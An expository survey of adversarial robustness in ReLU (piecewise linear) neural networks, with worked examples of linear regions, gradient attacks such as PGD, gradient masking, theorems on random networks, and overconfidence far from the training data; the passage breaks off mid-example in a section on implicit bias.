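# Adversarial robustness of piecewise linear neural networks and its relation to interpretability

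## What are piecewise linear networks, adversarial robustness and interpretability?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. A piecewise linear network computes a linear formula within each of many regions of its input space and switches to another at the border between regions. Most such networks are piecewise linear because they use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

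Piecewise linear networks classify images accurately, but an attacker can often make them misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such inputs. Adversarial examples predate deep learning. According to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers demonstrated them against linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found that following a model's gradients was an effective way to generate them. Interpretability is the study of how people can understand what a model computes and why. The linear pieces matter to both fields because a linear formula is easy to attack and easy to write down.

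### From one neuron to many flat pieces

A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies max(0, z) to the total z. With two inputs, the points where the total equals zero form a straight line. The neuron is off on one side of the line, where it outputs 0, and on in the rest of the plane, where its output grows in proportion to the distance from the line. With more inputs, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs, and a deep network stacks layers so that each receives the outputs of the one below.

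Two neurons are enough to show the whole structure:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The lines x₂ = −x₁ and x₂ = x₁ cut the plane into four wedges, and f has its own formula on each.

| Wedge | Neuron x₁ + x₂ | Neuron x₁ − x₂ | f | Gradient of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | 2x₂ | (0, 2) |
| Top | on | off | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) |
| Bottom | off | on | x₂ − x₁ | (−1, 1) |
| Left | off | off | 0 | (0, 0) |

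At the point (2, 1) the two totals are 3 and 1, so both neurons are on and f = 3 − 1 = 2, matching 2x₂. The gradient there is (0, 2), so raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, while a small change in x₁ leaves it unchanged. Neighbouring formulas give the same value along the lines where their regions meet, so the surface has creases but no jumps.

The list of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input is its activation pattern. Fixing the pattern removes the nonlinearity from a network of any size. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, derive the result by zeroing. An off neuron outputs zero whatever its weights are, so one can replace its weights and bias with zeros; an on neuron passes its total unchanged, so its weights stay. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each on neuron in the first layer and a 0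 for each off neuron. Then ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = D₁(W₁x + b₁), which is linear in x apart from the constant. The next layer gets the same treatment, and so on to the output. With L hidden layers the network collapses to

f(x) = Wx + b, where W = W_{L+1} D_L W_L … D₁ W₁

and b gathers the constants in the same way. In the example, the first-layer weights are the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the output weights are (1, −1). With both neurons on, W = (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). With the second neuron off, its row drops out and W = (1, 1).

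In one common usage, a linear region is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern. In the first layer, "this neuron is on" is a linear inequality in x, and the same is true in deeper layers once the states of the neurons below are fixed. A region is therefore the overlap of finitely many half-spaces, which is a convex polyhedron. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved this for any piecewise linear activation function in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, note that much of the literature overlooks the difference between regions with a single pattern and regions with a single formula. Two neighbouring patterns can yield the same formula, and the region formed by merging them need not be convex. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for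 ReLU Networks* (2019) also cautions that the area with a single formula can extend past the area with a single pattern.

Several other units are also piecewise linear. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative totals by a small slope instead of zeroing them. Maxout outputs the largest of several linear functions, and ReLU is the special case that compares z with 0. Max-pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest value in a patch. A ReLU network can represent any continuous piecewise linear function exactly, by a theorem of Arora and colleagues that *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) cites. Softplus, which computes log(1 + eᶻ), and GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, are smooth approximations of ReLU, so a network that uses them has no exact linear regions. Classifiers usually end with softmax, a smooth function that turns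 scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted class still depends only on the piecewise linear part.

### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to an original input x under some distance measure and that the model misclassifies. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance the attacker may use, and its meaning depends on the norm that measures the distance. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an l∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once by up to ε.

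Suppose a classifier built on the example network outputs "yes" when f is above zero and "no" otherwise. At (1, 3), f = 4. Lowering both coordinates by 2 gives (−1, 1), where f = 0 and the output changes to "no". That change has size 2 in l∞ and about 2.83 in l2, so a perturbation budget of 2.5 is enough to change the output at (1, 3) under l∞ but not under l2.

The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses budgets for images that were already established in the literature. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they are 8/255 in l∞ (8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale) and 0.5 in l2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the l∞ budget is 4/255. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows. Croce and colleagues call resistance to such changes necessary but not sufficient.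 NIST describes a real case that supports this, in which attackers evaded a commercial phishing detector by cropping, masking and blurring images, without any optimisation.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead report the share that survives the strongest attack they tried, which can only overstate robust accuracy, since a better attack might break more inputs. Proofs instead give lower bounds on robustness. A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the answer provably does not change. At (2, 1), a radius of 1 can be certified because every point less than 1 away, in either norm, has positive x₁ and x₂, so f is either 2x₂ or x₁ + x₂ and the answer stays "yes". No larger radius is possible, because f =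 0 at (2, 0). Large networks need dedicated certification methods, whose bounds are often well below the real robustness.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs the gradient of the loss, the number that training tries to make small, with respect to the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the l∞ version as

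xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL)),

where α is a step size and Π moves any point that has left the budget back to its edge. Take (2, 1) again, with an l∞ budget of 1.2 and steps of 0.8. Only x₂ affects f there, so the attack goes to (2, 0.2) and then tries (2, −0.6). The projection stops it at (2, −0.2), where f = −0.4 and the attack has succeeded. Starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, Mądry and colleagues found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better.

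Their defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, y is the correct label, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed versions. The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks tested.

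Many rival defences reported better results that did not hold up under later attacks, usually because of gradient masking. A masked gradient gives the attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples are close by. This happens in the left wedge of the example network. At (−2, 1) the output is 0, the answer is "no" and the gradient is (0, 0), so PGD never moves. Yet adding 0.6 to both coordinates gives f = 0.2 and the answer "yes". Starting PGD from a random point rarely helps, since only about one in 72 points within 0.6 of (−2, 1) in each coordinate lies outside the flat wedge. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using attacks that avoid the masking, they cut six of these to 9% accuracy or less. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47%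 accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is good evidence that its robustness was real.

Gradient masking has warning signs that are easy to check. It is suspicious if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, or if an attack without access to the gradients beats one with it. Any classifier's accuracy should fall to 0% under perturbations of unlimited size, so if it doesn't, the attack has probably failed to find adversarial examples that exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) documents a case of masking that two existing tests would have exposed before publication. To deal with masking, RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input. It scores the rest with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training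 data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack in its experiments.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. Research related to robustness uses the word for at least four properties, and a network can have one without the others.

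One form of interpretability is a readable input gradient, which is the derivative of a class score with respect to each input value. Drawn as an image, the gradient is called a saliency map, and it is brightest where a small change to the input would move the score most. People call it readable when the bright spots trace the object rather than looking like random noise. Lipton classifies saliency maps as post-hoc explanations, which can be informative without revealing the mechanism that produced the answer.

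Since f(x) = Wx + b on each region, computing W and b gives an exact local formula. Chu and colleagues' OpenBox method does this for every region that contains a training example. They compared it with LIME, a popular tool that fits an approximate linear model around each input, on small networks that distinguished pairs of clothing types. The OpenBox formulas reproduced the networks' predictions exactly, because they are exact by construction. LIME's predictions differed, by a wide margin on the harder pair, coats and pullovers.

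Each row of W is also the input gradient of one class score, so a ReLU network has an exact local formula whether or not anyone can interpret it. The coat-and-pullover formulas, for example, were accurate but cluttered. Each formula is also exact only within its region. At (2, 1), the formula 2x₂ gives x₁ no weight, but in the top wedge, half a unit away in l∞, x₁ counts as much as x₂.

Some models are designed to be interpretable. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. By his account, a short decision tree qualifies but a linear model with thousands of inputs does not, and a compact neural network may be more transparent than such a linear model. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people have named, such as "has wings", and compute the answer from those alone. Chu and colleagues retrained their networks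 while constraining the weights to be non-negative and sparse. The formulas then highlighted collars and shoulders, and test accuracy on coats and pullovers fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%.

Interpretability can also mean understanding a network's internals. In this usage, a feature is a property of the input that some internal quantity tracks, and a circuit is the set of neurons and connections that carries out a task. Researchers often cannot match single neurons to concepts. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. One response is to train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features from a large learned dictionary.

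In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with most weights forced to zero, leaving as few as about 1 in 1,000 nonzero. The circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of similar quality. The circuit that decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Freezing every other node at its average value left performance on the task intact, while removing the circuit's own nodes badly damaged it, which is strong evidence that these circuits perform the tasks. Sparsity makes the models less capable, and the method has not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding to single weights. These models use GELU,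 so their features and circuits can be studied even though they lack exact linear regions.

### Four meanings of "simple"

The most direct measure of a network's simplicity is its number of nonzero weights or neurons. But different networks can compute the same function with different counts. Splitting ReLU(x₁ + x₂) into two copies that each contribute half as much gives the example network a third neuron without changing its output, so its adversarial examples stay the same.

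The number of linear regions describes the function more directly, and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) ranks it among the most popular measures of complexity. The count depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions in use in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. These definitions give counts from 3 to 7 for one network with six hidden neurons, although all six give 4 for the example network. Exact counting is intractable in general, even with a single hidden layer.

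Real networks also have far fewer regions than they could. A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ possible activation patterns, but Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under reasonable assumptions, the average number of regions grows only like N raised to the input dimension, regardless of depth. On two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks learning to read handwritten digits, they counted about N²/2 regions, or about 1,800 for 60 neurons, and the number changed little during training. In the clothing experiments, the non-negative and sparse constraints reduced the number of activation patterns that occurred on boots and bags from 78 to 3.

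"Fewer features" means that a network represents or uses fewer distinct properties of the input. A network with many weights may still use few features. Lower curvature means that the gradient changes slowly as the input moves. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear region, but its gradient changes abruptly at each border (in the example, from (0, 2) to (1, 1) between the right and top wedges), so researchers measure how much the gradient changes over a small step.

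Several questions remain open. Why are ReLU networks fragile, and why are they often so confident about inputs unlike their training data? Would smooth activation functions fix either problem, and how much robustness can we prove? Are networks that are easier to interpret, in one of the four senses above, more robust to attack? Are simpler networks? Does adversarial training, which optimises only for robustness to attack, also make networks easier to understand?

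## Why do ReLU networks fail near their training data and far from it?

Near the training data, an attacker can use a ReLU network's linear formulas to combine thousands of tiny pixel changes into one large change in the score. Far from the data, the score and the network's confidence keep growing as the input moves away. This second failure follows from a theorem with very mild assumptions. The first is harder to explain precisely, because even a small perturbation of a real image usually crosses borders between regions with different linear formulas.

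### Thousands of tiny changes

Let g be the gradient of the score at an input x. While x + δ stays in the same region, the score changes by exactly g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. To raise the score as much as possible within an l∞ budget ε, the attacker sets each δᵢ to ε times the sign of gᵢ, so that no two contributions cancel. To lower it, the attacker flips every sign. Either way the score moves by

ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁,

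where ‖g‖₁ is the l1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In the example network this gives a shift of 2ε at (2, 1), which is why no radius above 1 could be certified there.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 input values. Suppose every entry of the score's gradient has size 0.01 and an attacker can change each input value by up to 8/255. Changing one value by the full amount moves the score by about 0.0003. Changing all of them in the worst directions moves it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. This is why a network can classify an image correctly under random noise but misclassify it under an adversarial perturbation that changes each pixel by no more than the noise did.

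*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear, at a time when the usual explanations were extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. The size of an l∞ perturbation does not depend on the number of inputs, but its effect on a linear score grows with that number. This argument led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step of ε times the sign of the loss gradient. PGD takes several smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time.

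"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first tested the fast gradient sign method on logistic regression, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This classifier is a single linear function across the whole input space, so the method finds the worst perturbation exactly. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. A maxout network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87% at ε = 0.1.

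Several control experiments favour linearity over the older explanations. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples built to fool it, although averaging should have removed errors caused by quirks of individual networks. Goodfellow and colleagues also followed the scores of one image along the attack direction. The scores changed in long straight segments, and the same wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, whereas wrong answers would come and go if adversarial examples sat in small isolated pockets. Adding random noise of size 0.25 to the training images left the error on adversarial examples at 86.2%, as expected if random signs mostly cancel. Training on the adversarial examples themselves reduced it to 17.9%.

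Linearity also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Two models trained on the same task with similar data end up with similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one set of weights is roughly aligned with the other. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an example made for the maxout network, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

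### Two gaps in the linear argument

The attacker's shift grows with the number of inputs, but the score can too, so a linear model in many dimensions is fragile only when its weights are poorly aligned with the inputs it classifies. Suppose the 3,072 gradient entries of size 0.01 are again the weights of a linear classifier, and each pixel value lies 0.5 above or below the average. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the score is typically about 0.28, and the attacker's shift of 0.96 easily reverses it. If the signs match the image's pattern exactly, the score is 15.4, and the same attack removes about 6% of it. The classifier for 3s and 7s was poorly aligned. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a person would not recognise its worst perturbation as related to the difference between the two digits.

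The argument's other gap is its assumption that x and x + δ lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a trained network's formula changes along a straight line. Images and their fast-gradient adversarial examples lay in different linear regions, and the network was significantly more nonlinear along the attack direction than along a random one. This refutes the assumption, but the argument could still hold in a looser form, in which the formula changes many times between the two points while the slope stays roughly the same. This looser form has been proved for networks with random weights.

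### Random networks are almost linear

Even a linear score with random weights can be reversed by a small perturbation. Let the input x have d values and length √d, and draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The score w · x is then typically about 1 in size, and its gradient, w, has length about 1. A step of length about 1 against the gradient therefore reverses the sign of a positive score, and a step along the gradient does the same for a negative one. This step has l2 length of about ‖x‖/√d, which is 1.8% of the input's length when d = 3,072. For a typical score, no much smaller perturbation would reverse the sign.

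*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that random ReLU networks are about as fragile. The result covers fully connected networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed non-zero input x, with probability approaching 1 as the input dimension d grows, following the gradient over a distance of order ‖x‖/√d (up to logarithmic factors) reverses the sign of the output. The output's initial magnitude is at most about √(log d), so following the gradient takes it through zero within about that distance unless the gradient becomes too small. That could happen only if too many neurons switched off along the path. But the path is so short that only about log d of the neurons that were clearly on can switch off in any layer, and the random matrices of a shrinking network transmit a strong gradient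 even without those neurons.

This explanation differs from an older one based on geometry alone. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point lies close to the boundary of any region that fills half of it, so every classifier that splits the sphere evenly has adversarial examples near most points. That argument depends on how the inputs are distributed, whereas the theorem of Daniely and Schacham holds for any input distribution, including those on which some other classifier is robust. They consider those distributions the interesting ones because people solve such tasks without being fooled.

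Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) replaced the path with one step in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their networks have input dimension d and a single hidden layer of k ReLU neurons, with k at least of order d(log d)² and at most exponential in a small power of d (about d^0.24). One gradient step of length of order ‖x‖/√d reverses the output's sign with high probability. They note that for ReLU networks, a fixed direction that does not depend on the input can replace the gradient. In simulations with one hidden layer, a single step of bounded size reversed the sign for all sampled inputs once d and k were above 50, and the step size needed stayed about the same as both grew.

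The proof has to handle the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient at every border. A calculation with the proof's model shows why these jumps have little effect. With 3,072 inputs, 100,000 hidden neurons and x of length √3,072 ≈ 55, the score is typically about 0.7 and the gradient has length about 0.7, so the attack needs a step of length about 1. Such a step at right angles to x turns the input by about 1/55 of a radian. The probability that a given random neuron switches on or off is that angle divided by π, or about 0.6%, so the step crosses about 570 borders. Each crossing adds or removes one neuron's contribution to the gradient, a vector of length about 0.003. These vectors point in unrelated directions, so their sum has a length of only about √570 × 0.003 ≈ 0.08, roughly a tenth of the gradient's length, and the slope is nearly the same at the end of the step as at the start.

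This estimate assumes a step chosen independently of the weights, but an attacker uses the weights to choose the step. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bounded the change in the gradient for all steps of a given length at once, including the step along the gradient. They describe a random network's landscape as simple at intermediate distances, well below ‖x‖, and possibly very complicated at larger ones. At distances far below 1, the jumps make the gradient irregular again, but these distances are too short to matter for the attack.

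*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves the result for any constant depth, provided that the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. This holds, for example, when each layer's width is polynomial in the width of every other. The constant in front of 1/√d grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee weakens as layers are added. The paper also shows that some limit on depth is necessary. A random ReLU network with at least d³ layers of suitable width computes, with probability at least 0.9, almost the same value for every input on the unit sphere, and so has no adversarial examples there.

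*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on network width and allows a broad class of activation functions. It does so by proving that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses, rather than throughout a ball around the input x. Montanari and Wu add that near-linearity is compatible with the rival account in which networks rely on real but easily disturbed patterns in the data.

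Recent work concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth have nearby adversarial examples at any width. The proof applies a version of the geometric argument to rotations of the input and gives no method for finding the examples. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the distance to order ‖x‖/√d for typical inputs, where d is now the total number of input values, and showed that one gradient step finds the example. Their proof covers smooth approximations of ReLU but not ReLU itself, for which they conjecture the same result. Both theorems also assume that the input has many channels at each position, whereas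 a colour photograph has three.

A network with random weights is untrained and its answers are arbitrary, so reversing one is not a meaningful mistake. The theorems carry over to a trained classifier only if training preserves the near-linearity, which Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question. Some evidence suggests that fragility at this scale survives training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even from odd digits, with inputs scaled to length 28, and for most of 1,000 test images gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. However, the nonlinearity measured along attack directions suggests that trained networks are less linear where it matters most. Adversarial training produces networks that largely withstand a single gradient step, so robust weights of some kind exist, and theorems about trained networks must account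 for how training changes the weights.

### One region out to infinity

Far from the data, the failure can be proved without any assumption about the distribution of the weights. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the probability that a ReLU classifier assigns to one of its classes tends to 1. That class need not be related to the input.

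The proof uses two facts about linear regions: there are finitely many, and each is convex. A ray that leaves a convex region can never return to it, because a convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The ray can therefore cross only finitely many borders, and beyond some distance it stays in one unbounded region. There the score of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ,

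where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The lead of the top class over any other class grows in proportion to α, while the constants stay the same. Softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast.

In the example network, suppose the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts the score f into the probability of "yes". At (2, 1) the score is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Scaling the input by ten gives (20, 10), which is still in the right wedge, where f = 2x₂, so the score is 20 and the probability is about two billionths below 1. If the training points all had coordinates between −3 and 3, the network's prediction at (20, 10) would be far closer to certain than its prediction at any training point.

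The theorem's only condition is that no two classes share the same gradient in any region. The left wedge violates this condition. The score there is 0 everywhere, so (−2, 1) and (−2000, 1000) both receive a probability of exactly 0.5. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine such a violation in a normally trained network, but they know of no way to enforce the condition during training. The phrase "almost any" excludes only the rays along which two classes tie for the highest score.

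Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, does not solve this problem. It divides all scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 10, the probability at (20, 10) drops back to 0.88, but at (200, 100) the divided score is 20 and the probability is again close to 1. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the network assigns these inputs high confidence.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until a standard network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence on each of four datasets, so the problem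 also occurs among valid images.

Goodfellow and colleagues had also found confident predictions on unscaled noise. They gave 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on digits and counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear softmax classifier made the error on 59.8% of the samples, so the error does not require depth. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores depend on the distance to a set of centres and fade to zero far from them, made no errors. Hein and colleagues proved that an RBF classifier's probabilities approach an even split between the classes as the input moves away from its centres. But RBF networks classify poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions to a low error.

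The same linearity affects predictions as well as confidence. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a proof that fully connected ReLU networks become linear along any direction from the origin, so they fail to extrapolate most nonlinear functions, although they can learn linear ones from sufficiently varied data. It cautions that this proof is about what gradient descent converges to, while the argument from regions is about what the architecture can represent.

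In some applications, "far" from the training data may mean only a few years. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem of Hein and colleagues to networks that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and the time of the prediction. Because time is an input, predicting for a later date moves the input along a ray. On synthetic and real data, the networks already showed the limiting behaviour a few years beyond the observed time points.

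Not all overconfidence comes from linear regions. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), logistic regression is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters, while recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right. Their calibration does not contradict the theorem, because a model can be well calibrated on inputs like its training data and still become certain about inputs far away.

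### Lowering confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues tried to reduce this overconfidence through training. Their simpler method, CEDA, fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises any confident answer to them. The stronger method, ACET, is a form of adversarial training. It first perturbs each noise image with PGD to make the network as confident as possible, within an l∞ budget of 0.3, and then penalises that confidence. An even split between the ten classes would give 10% confidence in each. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence in the top class was as follows:

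| Test images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Other everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise perturbed to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

Neither method increased the error on CIFAR-10, which was 8.87% for standard training and 8.44% for ACET. However, training on noise did not help with photographs of unfamiliar objects, which look much more like the training data than noise does. ACET also lowered the confidence on adversarial examples, although it was not trained on them. But on CIFAR-10, using the confidence to tell adversarial from genuine images worked about as well as chance.

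The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are ReLU networks. ACET raised the median factor by which noise must be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9. Hein and colleagues concluded that only changing the architecture could remove the problem. Later methods compute the probabilities differently.

One alteration is to treat the weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the single trained value of each weight with a normal distribution around it and averaged the prediction over that distribution. For two classes, the averaged probability is approximately the sigmoid of

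z = f / √(1 + (π/8)s²),

where s² is the variance of the score caused by the uncertainty in the weights. Along a ray, f grows in proportion to the distance, and so does s. The ratio therefore levels off, and the confidence stays below a limit that is less than 1. They proved that it is enough to treat only the last layer this way. The class predictions do not change, because z has the same sign as f, and with a technique known as the Laplace approximation one can apply the method to an already trained network.

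In the example network, the two neurons output 3 and 1 at (2, 1). If each of the two output weights has a variance of 1, then s² = 3² + 1² = 10 at that point, and the confidence there falls from 0.88 to 0.71. At (20, 10) it falls from almost 1 to 0.73. With a variance of 0.1, the confidence at (2, 1) is 0.84, but it climbs to 0.96 far out along the ray. More uncertainty in the weights has the benefit of lowering the confidence far from the data, but it also lowers the confidence near the data. Kristiadi and colleagues also derived this trade-off in general, though their proofs cover two classes and they rely on experiments for more than two. The confidence is only capped, and in the example it still rises slightly with distance.

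To make the network's confidence fall all the way to an even split between the classes, one needs some measure of how close an input is to the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added two density models, both mixtures of normal distributions, and fitted one to the training images and the other to a large collection of unrelated images. The final probabilities are a weighted average of the network's answer and an even split, and the weight shifts towards the even split as the input becomes more typical of the unrelated images. The mixture for unrelated images has to be the wider one, so that it dominates at large distances. The probability of each of the M classes then provably approaches 1/M as the distance to the nearest training point goes to infinity.

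The method also guarantees low confidence throughout whole neighbourhoods, much like a certified radius. Meinke and Hein took balls around noise images in which their model's confidence provably stays below 1.1/M, where M is the number of classes (11% for ten classes). They then ran PGD inside these balls to raise the confidence of other methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and each of those methods failed on at least one dataset. The guarantee depends on distance from the training images, though, and a photograph of an unfamiliar object may be quite close to them by that measure.

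The growth along rays can also serve as a warning that an input is far from the data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, uses a result about density models applied to the features (internal layer outputs) of a ReLU network. Far from the data, the features grow without limit, so their density tends to zero, and the method treats low density as a lack of evidence for its prediction. The proof requires the features to keep changing as the input moves away. The left wedge of the example network does not meet this condition, because both neurons stay off and output (0, 0) at any distance, so the density would not fall as the input moved away from the data.

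## Why does training settle on fragile ReLU networks when robust ones exist?

The theorems on random networks describe weights before training, so they don't explain why trained networks are fragile. Many settings of the weights fit the same training examples, and gradient training tends to end at particular ones. Researchers call this tendency the implicit bias of the training method and have mostly studied it as a reason why networks classify new data well. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, several theorems show that this bias can also lead to fragile solutions when robust ones exist.

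### A margin in the wrong space

The theorems build on a result about gradient flow on homogeneous networks, which Lyu and Li proved in 2019 and Ji and Telgarsky strengthened in 2020. Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights and biases by a positive constant c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, that power is 2.

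Suppose the network separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and trains on the logistic loss (the usual choice) or the exponential loss. Once the loss is low enough that the network must classify every training example correctly, three things follow. The loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

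θ is the list of all weights and biases. A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order requirements for an optimum, but it need not be an optimum. Only the direction of θ matters for robustness, because rescaling θ never changes the sign of the output.

This is a maximum-margin problem, since finding the smallest weights with outputs of at least 1 is equivalent to finding weights of a fixed size with the largest outputs. For a linear classifier w · x, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w · x|/‖w‖, so the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the data. In a ReLU network, that distance depends on how the neurons combine, not only on the parameter norm ‖θ‖. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which the network with the smallest weights has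 a boundary closer to the data than necessary.

Take d training points in d dimensions. Point i has the value √d in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and half of the points belong to each class. Let uⱼ be the j-th input coordinate divided by √d, so that point i has uᵢ = 1 and every other u equal to 0. Two networks with d neurons both output exactly yᵢ at every point i:

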